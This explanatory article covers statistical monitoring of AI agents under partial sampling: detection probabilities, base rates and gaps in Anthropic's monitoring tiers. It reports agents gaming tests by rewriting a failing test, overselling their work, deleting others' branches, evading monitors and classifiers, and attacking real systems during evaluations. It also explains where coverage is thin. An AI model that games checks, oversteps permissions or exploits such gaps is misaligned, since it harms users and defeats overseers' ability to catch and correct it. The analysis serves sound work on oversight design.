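# Reduced-sampling monitoring of AI agents and its effect on detecting misbehaviour

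## What it means to monitor an agent on only some of its actions

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Agents sometimes take actions the user would never have agreed to. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, describes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to run changes against a live database.

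Developers and users set a monitor over the agent to catch such actions. A monitor is a person, a classifier (a model that sorts its inputs into categories) or a language model that judges whether an action is acceptable. Checking every action would take too much time and money, so in practice the monitor receives only some of them. It may get a random sample, the actions that look risky, or fewer and fewer actions once the agent has a run of approvals. As a result, some bad actions run without the monitor judging them.

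An action here is one step that a monitor could check. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's actions and outputs on one task. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a system for supervising coding agents, represents a trajectory as a sequence of triples, each containing the agent's reasoning, its action and the result.

### One task of 200 actions

In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to find out why the billing program sometimes sends an invoice twice, fix it, and then clean up the old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code that other people may be using. Of the agent's 200 actions, 90 read or search files, 50 edit files inside the project, and 60 run shell commands, fetch web pages or use a shared system.

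All but two of the actions are fine. At action 88, a test for duplicate invoices keeps failing, and the agent rewrites it to pass regardless of what the program does. At action 163, the agent selects branches on the shared server by a name pattern and deletes eleven, two of which belong to a colleague. The deletion is based on a real entry in Anthropic's incident log, where the user's request was just as vague.

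A run of two hundred actions is fairly long. The coding agents that Wang and colleagues tested averaged between 23 and 69 steps per run, but each run was an attempt to fix a single bug. Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 risk update that its model Mythos Preview often works on tasks lasting hours or a day.

A blocking monitor judges an action before it runs and can stop it. At action 163, it would receive the delete command while the branches still existed, and flagging the command would prevent the deletion. The classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a blocking monitor. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. When it blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach.

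An offline monitor reads records after the actions have run. If it reviews the invoice trajectory that night, the colleague's branches are already gone and somebody has to restore them. However, it can use the record of the whole run. At action 88, a blocking monitor has little besides a rewritten test to go on, whereas the offline monitor also has the agent's closing message that all tests pass. In the same risk update, Anthropic argues that offline monitoring suits misbehaviour whose consequences people can reverse, or whose harm is small compared with the value of finding out about it.

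The two kinds can cover the same agent, and an operator may change the mix after something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. After several incidents that summer, the company added a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

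### Four rates

Suppose the firm runs 100 tasks like the invoice one. That makes 20,000 actions, of which 200 are bad. An offline monitor receives one action in ten, chosen at random.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor passes it | Never reaches the monitor | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 16 | 4 | 180 | 200 |
| Acceptable actions | 99 | 1,881 | 17,820 | 19,800 |
| All actions | 115 | 1,885 | 18,000 | 20,000 |

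Four rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | Share of all actions that are bad | 200 / 20,000 = 1% |
| Sampling rate (s) | Share of actions that reach the monitor | 2,000 / 20,000 = 10% |
| Recall (r) | Of the bad actions that reach the monitor, the share it flags | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| False positive rate (f) | Of the acceptable actions that reach the monitor, the share it flags | 99 / 1,980 = 5% |

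In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a set of test cases for monitors, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) call one minus recall the "miss rate" (here 4 / 20, or 20%) and f the "false alarm rate". They tested 22 language models as monitors and found that models that missed less misbehaviour tended to flag more innocent behaviour.

Recall and the false positive rate measure a monitor's performance only on the actions it receives. A vendor could truthfully advertise the monitor in the table as catching 80% of bad actions, even though the firm catches 16 out of 200, or 8%.

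Recall also depends on the kind of bad action. Anthropic tested the Claude Code classifier on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go, and it caught about 94%. It caught 83% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The second figure is closer to real use, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 91%, allowing for chance alone. The false positive rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff.

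The base rate is the hardest of the four to know, because finding the bad actions is the monitor's job. Anthropic's offline monitors flagged between 0.3% and 1.2% of the internal traffic used to test them, including false alarms, so the 1% in the example is probably high. When the base rate is low, most flags can be false alarms. In the table, 99 of the 115 flags are false alarms, even though the monitor wrongly flags only one acceptable action in twenty, because acceptable actions far outnumber bad ones.

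### Why checking everything is costly

The first drawback of monitoring is the computation it requires. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, measured how much computation a language model needs to check every action of four agents. The monitor read roughly 4,000 tokens (word fragments) per action and used between 4 and 64 times as much computation as the agent used to produce it. Their agents were fairly small models, and the same monitor would use less computation relative to a larger agent. Less frequent checks can still add a lot of computation. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, an agent working alone used 1.42 million tokens per task. With a monitor stepping in at every third step, the agent and monitor together used 2.38 million, partly because the runs became longer.

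Delay matters mainly for a blocking monitor, because the agent has to wait for its verdict. The monitor that Fayyazi and colleagues timed took 33 seconds per call, so checking all 200 actions of the invoice task would add an hour and fifty minutes. Some monitors are faster. Claude Code's classifier begins with a one-word answer, but Anthropic still warns in its documentation that each separate check adds a round trip before the action can run. An offline monitor of the same size would use as much computation without delaying the agent.

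Monitoring also takes human attention, which is harder to buy more of. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most edits, shell commands and network requests, which could mean about 110 questions for the invoice task. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of such prompts and that over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls approval fatigue. Prompts therefore rarely change the outcome, but the acceptance rate isn't proof of fatigue, because careful users would also accept 93% of prompts if 93% of the requests were fine.

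An automated monitor reduces this burden but doesn't remove it, because people still have to review the flags. If the monitor checked every action, a 5% false positive rate would produce about ten false alarms per invoice task, while Anthropic's 0.4% rate would produce fewer than one. Yang and colleagues warn that too many false alarms can overwhelm downstream reviewers, and there may be few of them. In April 2026, researchers at the end of Anthropic's offline pipeline were reading about 50 trajectories a week.

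### Four ways of checking less

With random sampling, the operator fixes a sampling rate in advance and a random number generator picks the actions. Nothing about the action, the agent or the agent's past affects the choice. At a rate of 10%, actions 88 and 163 each have a one in ten chance of reaching the monitor. The operator also has to choose whether to sample individual actions or whole trajectories. Sampling a tenth of all actions gives the monitor about 20 from each 200-action task, while sampling a tenth of all trajectories gives it every action from about one task in ten and none from the rest.

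Anthropic's risk update likens the gaps in its offline coverage to a fixed reduction in the monitor's recall. The comparison holds well for a purely random sample, because unchecked actions differ from checked ones only by chance. It needs to be justified for the other ways of checking less, because each of them leaves out actions based on something other than chance.

A gate is a first check that takes little compute and decides which actions reach the monitor. It can be a small model or a list. Claude Code uses a fixed order, starting with the user's own rules. Next, read-only actions and most edits inside the project go ahead without a check. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. The people who wrote the list therefore decided, before the task existed, which actions would go unchecked.

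On the invoice task, a gate like this would send 60 of the 200 actions to the monitor, an overall sampling rate of 30%. The rate would be 100% for shell commands and zero for edits, so the monitor would check the branch deletion at action 163 but not the rewritten test at action 88. Anthropic lets project edits through because people can review them later in the version history, but that safeguard works only if someone reviews them.

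Under a streak rule, the operator writes a formula that sets the sampling rate from the monitor's earlier verdicts. *Cadence* contains a working example, though Wang and colleagues built it to keep agents from botching a bug fix, not to catch misconduct. The monitor first checks the agent at step 5. After each mild verdict, the gap to the next check grows by two steps, up to 20, and after a serious verdict it returns to five. If every verdict on the invoice task were mild, the checks would fall at actions 5, 12, 21, 32, 45, 60, 77 and 96, and then every 20 actions. That makes 13 checks in all, compared with 40 at a constant gap of five.

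Neither bad action occurs at a step where the monitor runs a check. In *Cadence*, the monitor also reads the steps since its previous check, so it would see the rewritten test eight actions late and the deleted branches thirteen actions late. Under a streak rule that covered only the current action, it would see neither.

A user grants a standing permission once, in response to a single command. When Claude Code asks to run a project's tests, for example, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any text, so this permission covers every later command that begins with "npm test". According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves such a rule for all future sessions in the same code repository, whereas permission to edit files expires when the session ends.

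How much oversight such an answer removes depends on the command. A permission to run tests would not affect either of the two bad actions. But suppose the developer had approved an ordinary upload of code at action 40 and added a standing permission for "git push". The same command, with an extra word, deletes branches on the server, so the permission would also have covered action 163, and the developer would not have been asked about it. Anthropic limits this problem when a user switches from manual approval to the classifier. Claude Code then suspends permissions broad enough to allow any code to run, because otherwise the classifier would never receive the commands that could do the most damage. Narrower permissions stay in force.

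Real systems combine these methods. In Claude Code, a standing permission and a gate both come before the blocking monitor, and an offline monitor may later review a random sample of the actions that ran.

### What silence can mean

Suppose the invoice task ends and no flag has appeared. The developer has a clean record, meaning a period in which the monitor raised no flag. This record doesn't show whether the monitor checked the agent's actions and found nothing or didn't check them.

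In the table, 184 bad actions passed without a flag. The monitor examined four of them and judged them wrongly, and the other 180 never reached it. A log of flags alone can't distinguish these cases, so a second log must record which actions the monitor received. The system's design can also remove some of this ambiguity. When Claude Code sends an action to Anthropic's server for review and the server's check fails, the program refuses the action, so a missing verdict is never treated as approval. This safeguard doesn't cover actions that a gate or a standing permission let through, because they get no verdict in the first place.

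The difference matters most when someone uses the clean record to decide how much to check next. If the firm took a quiet month as a sign of good behaviour and halved its sampling rate to 5%, it could expect about 58 flags per 20,000 actions instead of 115, even if the agent's behaviour had not changed.

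## How random sampling changes the chance of detection and the meaning of silence

Under random sampling, monitoring detects a bad action only if the sample includes it (probability s, the sampling rate) and the monitor then flags it (probability r, the recall). The chance of detection is therefore s × r. For the billing firm, this is 0.1 × 0.8, or the 8% found earlier.

An agent that misbehaves several times gives the monitor several chances. Each bad action escapes with probability 1 − sr. If the escapes are independent of one another, all n bad actions escape with probability (1 − sr)^n, so the chance of catching at least one is:

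1 − (1 − sr)^n

With a recall of 90%, the formula gives these results:

| Sampling rate | Chance of catching a single bad action | Chance of catching at least one of ten | Bad actions needed for about a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | over 99.9% | 1 |
| 25% | 22.5% | 92% | 9 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 37% | 50 |
| 0.2% | 0.18% | 1.8% | 1,280 |

When an agent misbehaves repeatedly, the extra opportunities to catch it make up for most of the missed checks at a sampling rate of 25%, but for almost none of them at 0.2%. At the lower rate, an agent that misbehaves ten times will usually go undetected every time. A single disastrous action, such as deleting a database, gives no extra opportunities, so reducing the sampling rate from 100% to 25% lowers the chance of detection from 90% to 22.5%.

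An operator can use the same reasoning to plan how many checks to run. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors question AI developers' staff about work that AI did for them, to find out whether anyone understands it. If a quarter of such audits would end in failure, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in twenty would fail, it takes 90 audits. Those figures assume that failures are independent and that an auditor always recognises one. A monitor doesn't always recognise misbehaviour, so the operator has to replace the failure rate with p × r, the base rate times the recall. With the billing firm's base rate of 1% and recall of 80%, a 99% chance of at least one catch takes about 573 checked actions.

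All of this assumes that the agent misbehaves no more often when the monitor isn't looking.

### How long the first catch takes

Let D be the average number of bad actions up to and including the first one caught. The first bad action always adds one to the count. It escapes with probability 1 − sr, in which case an average of D more bad actions follow, up to and including the one caught. So D = 1 + (1 − sr)D, which gives D = 1/(sr).

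For the billing firm, D is 12.5. Since one action in a hundred is bad, the first catch comes after about 1,250 actions on average, or a little over six invoice tasks. Checking every action with the same monitor would reduce D to 1.25. Some waits are much longer than the average, and about one time in twenty, the first 36 bad actions all go undetected.

A reviewer's workload depends instead on how many actions they must check to make the first catch, which averages 1/(pr). *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) measured this number on three collections of coding-agent records. The study used fixed rules to mark clear misbehaviour, such as changing a test file, and then checked the actions in random order. The first marked action appeared after about 6, 91 and 29 actions in the three collections. If the reviewer recognises every case, the 91 actions in the second collection correspond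 to a base rate of about 1.1%. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, because that collection came from tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating.

### Single actions or whole trajectories

Suppose an agent takes 20 bad steps in one trajectory, the sampling rate (s) is 5% and the recall (r) is 90%. If the operator samples single actions, each bad step has its own 4.5% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one is about 60%. If the operator samples whole trajectories, the monitor receives either all 20 steps or none of them. It will almost certainly flag something if it receives them, but that happens only one time in twenty, so the chance of detection, s × [1 − (1 − r)^20], can't exceed 5%.

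Both methods catch an average of 0.9 bad steps, but trajectory sampling produces about 18 flags one time in twenty and none the rest of the time. An operator who wants to know whether the agent misbehaves at all learns most of that from the first flag, so the other 17 add little.

This ranking does not always hold. If a bad trajectory contains only one bad step, both methods have the same chance of catching it, s × r. Recall may also be higher when the monitor can read the whole run, as with the rewritten test in the invoice task. If recall were 30% on isolated actions and 90% on actions in context, trajectory sampling would be three times as likely to catch a single bad step (4.5% against 1.5%). Action sampling would overtake it if the trajectory had four or more bad steps. An operator can send the monitor each sampled action with the steps before it, which recovers some context but gives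 the monitor more to read.

The 60% figure also depends on the monitor's errors being independent, so that missing one bad step makes it no more likely to miss the next. Real monitors tend to repeat their mistakes. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which a coding agent looked up the official fix in the project's history, when its task was to work out the fix itself. The model described this as "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after reading a report about the exploit. If an agent did the same thing 20 times, this monitor could miss it every time for the same reason.

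In the extreme case, a monitor with 90% recall always detects nine out of ten kinds of misbehaviour and never detects the tenth. If all 20 bad steps are of one kind, taking more samples helps only if the monitor can detect that kind. So the chance of detection is the recall r times the chance that at least one of the steps is sampled.

| 20 bad steps in one trajectory, s = 5% | Sampling actions | Sampling trajectories |
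|---|---|---|
| Recall 90%, independent errors | 60% | 5.0% |
| Recall 90%, same error on every step | 58% | 4.5% |
| Recall 30%, independent errors | 26% | 5.0% |
| Recall 30%, same error on every step | 19% | 1.5% |

Shared errors narrow the gap between the methods from 55 to 53 percentage points for the strong monitor and from 21 to 18 for the weak one. This loss is small but grows with the number of bad steps, because action sampling's chance of detection approaches 100% when errors are independent but can never exceed the monitor's recall when they are shared. If the monitor never recognises a kind of misbehaviour, neither method will detect it, and the operator needs a different monitor.

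### What an alarm and a silence are worth

A developer reading the record afterwards can use Bayes' rule to infer from a flag or a silence what the agent probably did. If 1% of actions are bad, the prior odds that a given action is bad are 1 to 99. The developer multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio to get the updated odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the action is bad divided by its probability if the action is acceptable.

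A bad action produces a flag with probability sr, and an acceptable one with probability sf, where f is the false positive rate. The likelihood ratio of a flag is sr/sf = r/f, so the sampling rate cancels out. At the billing firm the ratio is 0.8/0.05 = 16, so a flag raises the odds that an action is bad from 1:99 to 16:99, a probability of about 14%. This matches the firm's table, where 16 of the 115 flags were real. If the monitor had checked every action, it would have produced ten times as many flags, and about 14% of them would still have been real.

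Silence does depend on the sampling rate. Its likelihood ratio is:

(1 − sr) / (1 − sf)

A good monitor might have r = 0.9 and f = 0.01. At full coverage the ratio is 0.1/0.99, so one opportunity to misbehave that passes without an alert divides the odds of misbehaviour by about 10. At a sampling rate of 25% the ratio is 0.775/0.9975, so it divides the odds by only about 1.3. If the opportunities are independent, about nine such opportunities in a row at 25% give as much reassurance as one at full coverage, and at 0.2% it takes about 1,290.

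The absence of a flag is more informative when a log shows which actions the monitor checked. The billing firm's monitor passed 1,885 actions, of which four, or 0.2%, were bad. Among the 18,000 actions it didn't check, 1% were bad, the same as the overall rate. Without the log, the firm can't separate these two groups and can only assign every unflagged action a 0.9% chance of being bad.

Evidence from a long silence can still accumulate, but it does so more slowly when the misbehaviour is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how strong the evidence from a clean result is when testers try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. Suppose the model produces harm in either 1% or 0.5% of tests, and the testers want to know which. If 520 independent tests produce no harm, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If the two candidate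 rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.3, because 520 clean tests would be unsurprising at either rate.

Random sampling has nearly the same effect as running fewer tests. If a monitor read a random quarter of the 520 results and missed nothing in them, the factor of 14 would drop to about 2.

Kaur also compared a clean result with a single observed failure, again as evidence for distinguishing a harm rate from half that rate. With 520 tests, the clean result is stronger evidence when the higher rate is above about 0.13%, and one failure is stronger below that. When misbehaviour is rare, an operator can therefore learn more from one confirmed catch than from a long period with no detections.

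### What base rate a clean record rules out

A developer may also want to turn a clean record into an upper limit on the base rate. A shortcut for this is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes for surgeons. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is above 30, its risk could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence.

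The 3 comes from asking which risk would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no cases. That risk solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives np ≈ 3. A monitor flags a checked action for real misbehaviour with probability p × r, so the limit for n checked actions without a flag becomes:

p ≈ 3/(nr)

The 95% means that if the true base rate were above this limit, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. It isn't the probability that the rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the developer believed beforehand.

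Here n is the number of actions checked, not the number the agent took. If the billing firm's 2,000 checks had found nothing, the limit would be about 0.19%, which still allows for 38 bad actions among the 20,000. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the monitor would have checked 40 actions, and the limit would be about 9%, or some 1,800 bad actions. Recall affects the limit just as much, so if the firm had assumed a recall of 80% and the monitor's recall was actually 40%, the true limit would be twice as high.

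Taken literally, the rule would almost never apply to this firm, because a 5% false positive rate produces about 100 false alarms in 2,000 checks. Veterinary scientists have the same difficulty when they certify a region as free of a cattle disease. They usually follow up every positive test until they have confirmed it or shown it to be false, according to a review of certification methods (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024). An operator can do the same and treat a flag that a reviewer clears as no flag. But reviewers will sometimes clear a real case, which lowers the recall used in the formula.

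Meletis and colleagues also describe a way to judge a surveillance programme before it starts. Investigators choose the lowest infection rate that would matter to them, called the design prevalence, and calculate the chance that the programme would detect an infection at that rate. The formula is again 1 − (1 − pr)^n. If the billing firm chose a design prevalence of one bad action in a thousand, its 2,000 checks would have an 80% chance of catching at least one. One time in five, the firm would find none despite about 20 bad actions in its traffic.

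Clustering weakens the limit further. Bad actions tend to come in groups, because an agent that misreads its instructions may act on the mistake for the rest of the run. Two hundred actions from one trajectory therefore carry less information than 200 from different trajectories. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a standard correction for animals in the same herd, the design effect:

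D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

In this formula, D is the design effect, b is the number of animals sampled per herd, and ρ measures how alike animals in the same herd are, from 0 (no more alike than any other animals) to 1 (identical). Dividing the sample size by D gives the effective sample size.

Suppose the billing firm wants a limit for the agent's tasks in general, and ρ is 0.05. If its 2,000 checks cover ten whole trajectories, b is 200 and D is about 11. This reduces the effective sample to about 183 actions and raises the limit from 0.19% to about 2%. If the checks are spread over all 100 trajectories, b is about 20, D is about 2 and the limit is about 0.37%. The correction is approximate, and the firm would need records of past misbehaviour to estimate ρ, which it won't have if its record is clean. A random sample of single actions needs no such correction if the firm only wants a limit on the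 share of bad actions in those 100 tasks, because the random draw already mixes the trajectories.

### How often coding agents misbehave in real use

These formulas need a realistic base rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research lab Transluce, provides one based on 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. Some sessions came from Transluce's staff and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers.

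Transluce looked for overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when it leads the user to believe that its work is more complete or better tested than the record supports. It evades monitoring when it weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into live use.

A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session against written criteria. The researchers had drafted the criteria with another model, tried them on 100 random sessions and revised them after reading cases marked severe. They then had a third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue that each severe case was innocent and decide whether the original verdict should stand. This step makes the severe figures more trustworthy than the totals. But the severe figures may well be too low, because the step only guards against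 false alarms and the judge was told to treat uncertain cases as not severe.

| Share of sessions | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce staff, all cases | Transluce staff, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

These are rates per session, and the rate per action is far lower. Sessions in *SWE-chat* average about 59 actions. If each session with severe monitor evasion contained one such act, the base rate would be about one action in 3,100, or 0.03%, compared with 1% at the invented billing firm. At that rate, even the good monitor with r = 0.9 and f = 0.01 would raise about 35 false alarms for each real one.

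Catches would also be rare. An operator who sampled a tenth of these sessions with a recall of 90% would catch a severe evasion about once every 585 sessions, and would miss about ten others in that time. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the operator would catch one about every 29,000 sessions.

One user accounted for 41 of the severe evasions, almost half of the total, possibly because that user's instructions included explicit rules for code review that the agent could break. If an operator read every session from a random tenth of users, the sample would miss that user nine times in ten, and the estimated rate would be far too low. A random tenth of all sessions would very probably include some of the 41.

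The 0.0% rate in Transluce's own traffic covers 3,671 sessions, so it represents at most one severe evasion after rounding. If there were none, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the true rate at about 0.09% with a recall of 90%, or about 0.16% with a recall of 50%. Both are far below the 1.9% in the public sessions, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference. But the limit applies only to sessions like those of Transluce's staff. The session count also overstates how often the agents were tested because, as Transluce points out, many coding sessions involve no review or monitoring that an agent could weaken.

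Some behaviours are rarer still. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found that a behaviour they call calculator hacking occurred in 35 of every 100,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4, although they had predicted fewer than two. A reviewer who read 1,000 random conversations and recognised every case would have had about a 30% chance of finding one. The researchers also planned in advance to test whether any new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of the traffic. By the rule of three, a monitor that missed nothing would have to check about 100,000 conversations without finding a case to rule out a rate above that threshold, and one with a recall of 50% would have to check about 200,000.

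## How much AI companies sample, and what their monitoring missed

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists the rates at which offline monitors sample the AI traffic of the company's own staff. The rates range from every exchange to one in 5,000.

Two monitors, both language models, read this traffic. The completion monitor receives only what the agent wrote at one step, including its reasoning. The prompt monitor also receives the text the agent was responding to, which normally includes the earlier steps of the task. The rates depend mainly on the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it.

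| Traffic | Monitor | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with written reasoning, most common agent scaffolds | Completion | 100% |
| Other steps with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion | 5% |
| Steps with actions, most common agent scaffolds | Prompt | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt | 0.2% |
| All traffic, in addition to the above | Prompt | 0.02% |
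| Anything the completion monitor flags | Prompt | 100% |

These rates apply to most of Anthropic's staff. The pipeline also leaves out most evaluations and all reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards. Separate monitors cover that training.

Anthropic kept the same percentages in its August 2026 Risk Report, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes at length. By then it had moved the prompt monitor to a newer model and narrowed the 25% tier to actions that might have an impact. It acknowledged that the extra 0.02% was not consistent and excluded some non-coding use. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), roughly half of the text from agent scaffolds reaches the prompt monitor at some point.

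The chance that a bad action is flagged therefore depends heavily on where it happens. In Anthropic's April tests, the completion monitor flagged 72% of single steps written by a model playing a misaligned AI. Suppose the prompt monitor has a recall of 90% and the two monitors' misses are independent. On a common scaffold, both would fail to flag a bad action about 22% of the time (0.28 × 0.775), so the chance of a flag is about 78%. The chance is below 4% for tool use outside the common scaffolds, and about 0.2% where only the prompt monitor applies.

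Long tasks improve these odds because the monitor receives each sampled step along with its history. On the invoice task, the agent rewrites the test at action 88 of 200, so 113 steps contain the rewrite, either as the current action or as part of the history. The prompt monitor is practically certain to receive at least one of them at a sampling rate of 25%, but has about a 20% chance at 0.2%. It still has to detect one edit among many steps, and its accuracy tends to fall as transcripts get longer.

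### From flags to human readers

Most flags never reach a person. A second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm, removing 95% of the prompt monitor's flags. A summarising tool then picks out the most concerning of the rest, and researchers read about 50 trajectories a week. The prompt monitor flagged 1% of ordinary internal traffic in the April tests, so about one exchange in 2,000 would be flagged and get through the filter. At that rate, 100,000 monitored exchanges would produce about 50 flags, enough to account for all the trajectories researchers read in a week.

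Overall recall is the monitor's recall multiplied by the filter's. To test the filter, Anthropic put five transcripts of staged attacks into one day's traffic, and the filter kept four. With only five cases, the true share it keeps could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. If the filter keeps 80% of the real cases from both monitors, the 78% chance on a common scaffold drops to about 63%, before accounting for the summarising tool's selection.

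The filter has also dropped real incidents. On two occasions, Mythos Preview mistakenly deleted large numbers of jobs, the computations that staff run on a shared cluster. The monitor flagged both exchanges, but the pipeline didn't surface either. Anthropic says this happened because the second stage concentrates on a few severe risks, such as a model copying itself out of the company, and the deletions didn't resemble any of them. The pipeline did surface several of the model's most dangerous actions during deployment, and some dishonesty that nobody had noticed by other means.

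According to Mowshowitz's summary of the August figures, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but lost more than half of the real alarms in two cases. He thinks such losses are probably tolerable if they are close to random, since enough real alarms would still get through, but a serious problem if they follow a pattern. The same condition applies to misbehaviour missed through sampling.

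### Whether a gap in coverage acts like lower recall

Anthropic concedes that its monitoring coverage has gaps that an AI with enough knowledge of its situation could in principle predict. Its main evidence that Mythos Preview wouldn't exploit these gaps, and that they only reduce recall by a fixed amount, is that the model didn't mention them when researchers asked it to guess the pipeline's most important weaknesses.

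This evidence addresses an agent that misbehaves where it expects no monitoring. But misbehaviour can be more common in thinly sampled traffic without any such intention, simply because the work there is different. Suppose tier i carries a share wᵢ of the traffic, with a base rate pᵢ and a sampling rate sᵢ. The share of bad actions that reach the monitor is then:

Σ wᵢpᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢpᵢ

If the base rate is the same in every tier, this equals the average sampling rate, and the gaps really do act like a fixed reduction in recall. Otherwise it can be far off. Take a company that samples half its traffic at 25% and half at 0.2%, an average of 12.6%:

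| Where the bad actions happen | Share that reach the monitor |
|---|---|
| Evenly across both halves | 12.6% |
| 90% in the half sampled at 25% | 22.5% |
| 90% in the half sampled at 0.2% | 2.7% |

If most of the bad actions are in the thinly sampled half and the company assumes they are spread evenly, it will estimate about 21 bad actions for every 100 that occurred.

The base rate of misbehaviour probably varies across traffic. Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of public coding sessions and almost none in its own staff's sessions. Anthropic wrote in August that cybersecurity evaluations are unusually likely to produce dangerous behaviour, because they reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. Most evaluations were also outside the offline pipeline, so at least that part of the traffic combined a high base rate with low coverage, without any agent needing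 to plan it.

The comparison between a low sampling rate and low recall fails when the sampling rate is zero. A monitor with low recall will eventually flag an agent that keeps misbehaving, provided the monitor's misses are independent. But if nobody monitors an employee's traffic, an agent working for that employee can misbehave any number of times without being flagged.

Applying a published rate of misbehaviour to unmonitored completions requires the same assumption, that they are like the monitored ones. Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Mythos 5.1, reported that the model worked around safety classifiers, or started other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a task takes 200 completions, the rate per task could be as high as 2%.

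### The argument that a model would attack never or at least twice

Anthropic's second reason for trusting partial coverage is that if Mythos Preview ever tried to cause serious harm, it would probably try more than once, giving the monitors several chances to catch it.

The supporting calculation assumes that the model meets n good opportunities and independently takes each one with probability p. The chance that it attacks exactly once is:

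np(1 − p)^(n−1)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that this is highest when p = 1/n, where it equals (1 − 1/n)^(n−1). With three opportunities, that is 44%. As n grows, it falls towards 1/e, or about 37%. So even at the attack rate that makes a single attack most likely, the chance of either no attack or at least two is 56% for three opportunities and approaches 63% for many. (Anthropic's printed formula lacks a "1 −", but its percentages are right.)

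However, the 63% includes cases in which the model never attacks. If it has many opportunities and the expected number of attacks is one, the chances are 37% for no attack, 37% for exactly one and 26% for two or more. Among models that attack at all, 58% would do so only once, or 95% if the expected number were 0.1. Repeated attacks are more likely than a single attack only when the expected number is above about 1.26. The calculation shows that the chance of exactly one attack is at most about 37%, but not that a model which attacks once will probably do so again.

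A second attack also helps only if the monitors sample enough. Suppose the number of attacks follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent rare events, with mean λ. The number of attacks caught then also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean λsr. The chance that the model attacks at least once and the monitors catch nothing is:

e^(−λsr) − e^(−λ)

The first term is the chance of no catch, and the second removes the cases with no attack. For any sampling rate, one value of λ makes this chance as high as possible. With a recall of 90%:

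| Sampling rate | Chance of a catch if there are two attacks | Highest chance of attacks with no catch | Expected attacks at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 4% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 40% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 9% | 83% | 3.2 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 99% | 6.3 |

Anthropic's reasoning works well at full coverage, which its completion monitor has on the most common scaffolds. At 0.2% coverage, if a model attacked six times on average, the monitors would almost always miss every attempt. The actual chance of detection is somewhat higher for long tasks, because a later sample may include the earlier attack.

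### Searching old transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, and Anthropic responded by checking its own evaluations. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents on 30 July.

All three incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve secret text from a target machine. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, according to a later Anthropic assessment. In four separate runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped once it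 identified them as real.

Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises had known about the error. In its July report, Anthropic acknowledged that both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic usually samples evaluation transcripts, and a modest sample could easily have missed the three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts scanned. A reviewer who read a random tenth of the transcripts and recognised every case would have had a 47% chance of finding at least one of the six runs, and a 0.3% chance of finding at least one from each incident. To have a 90% chance of finding any, the reviewer would have had to read about a third of the transcripts.

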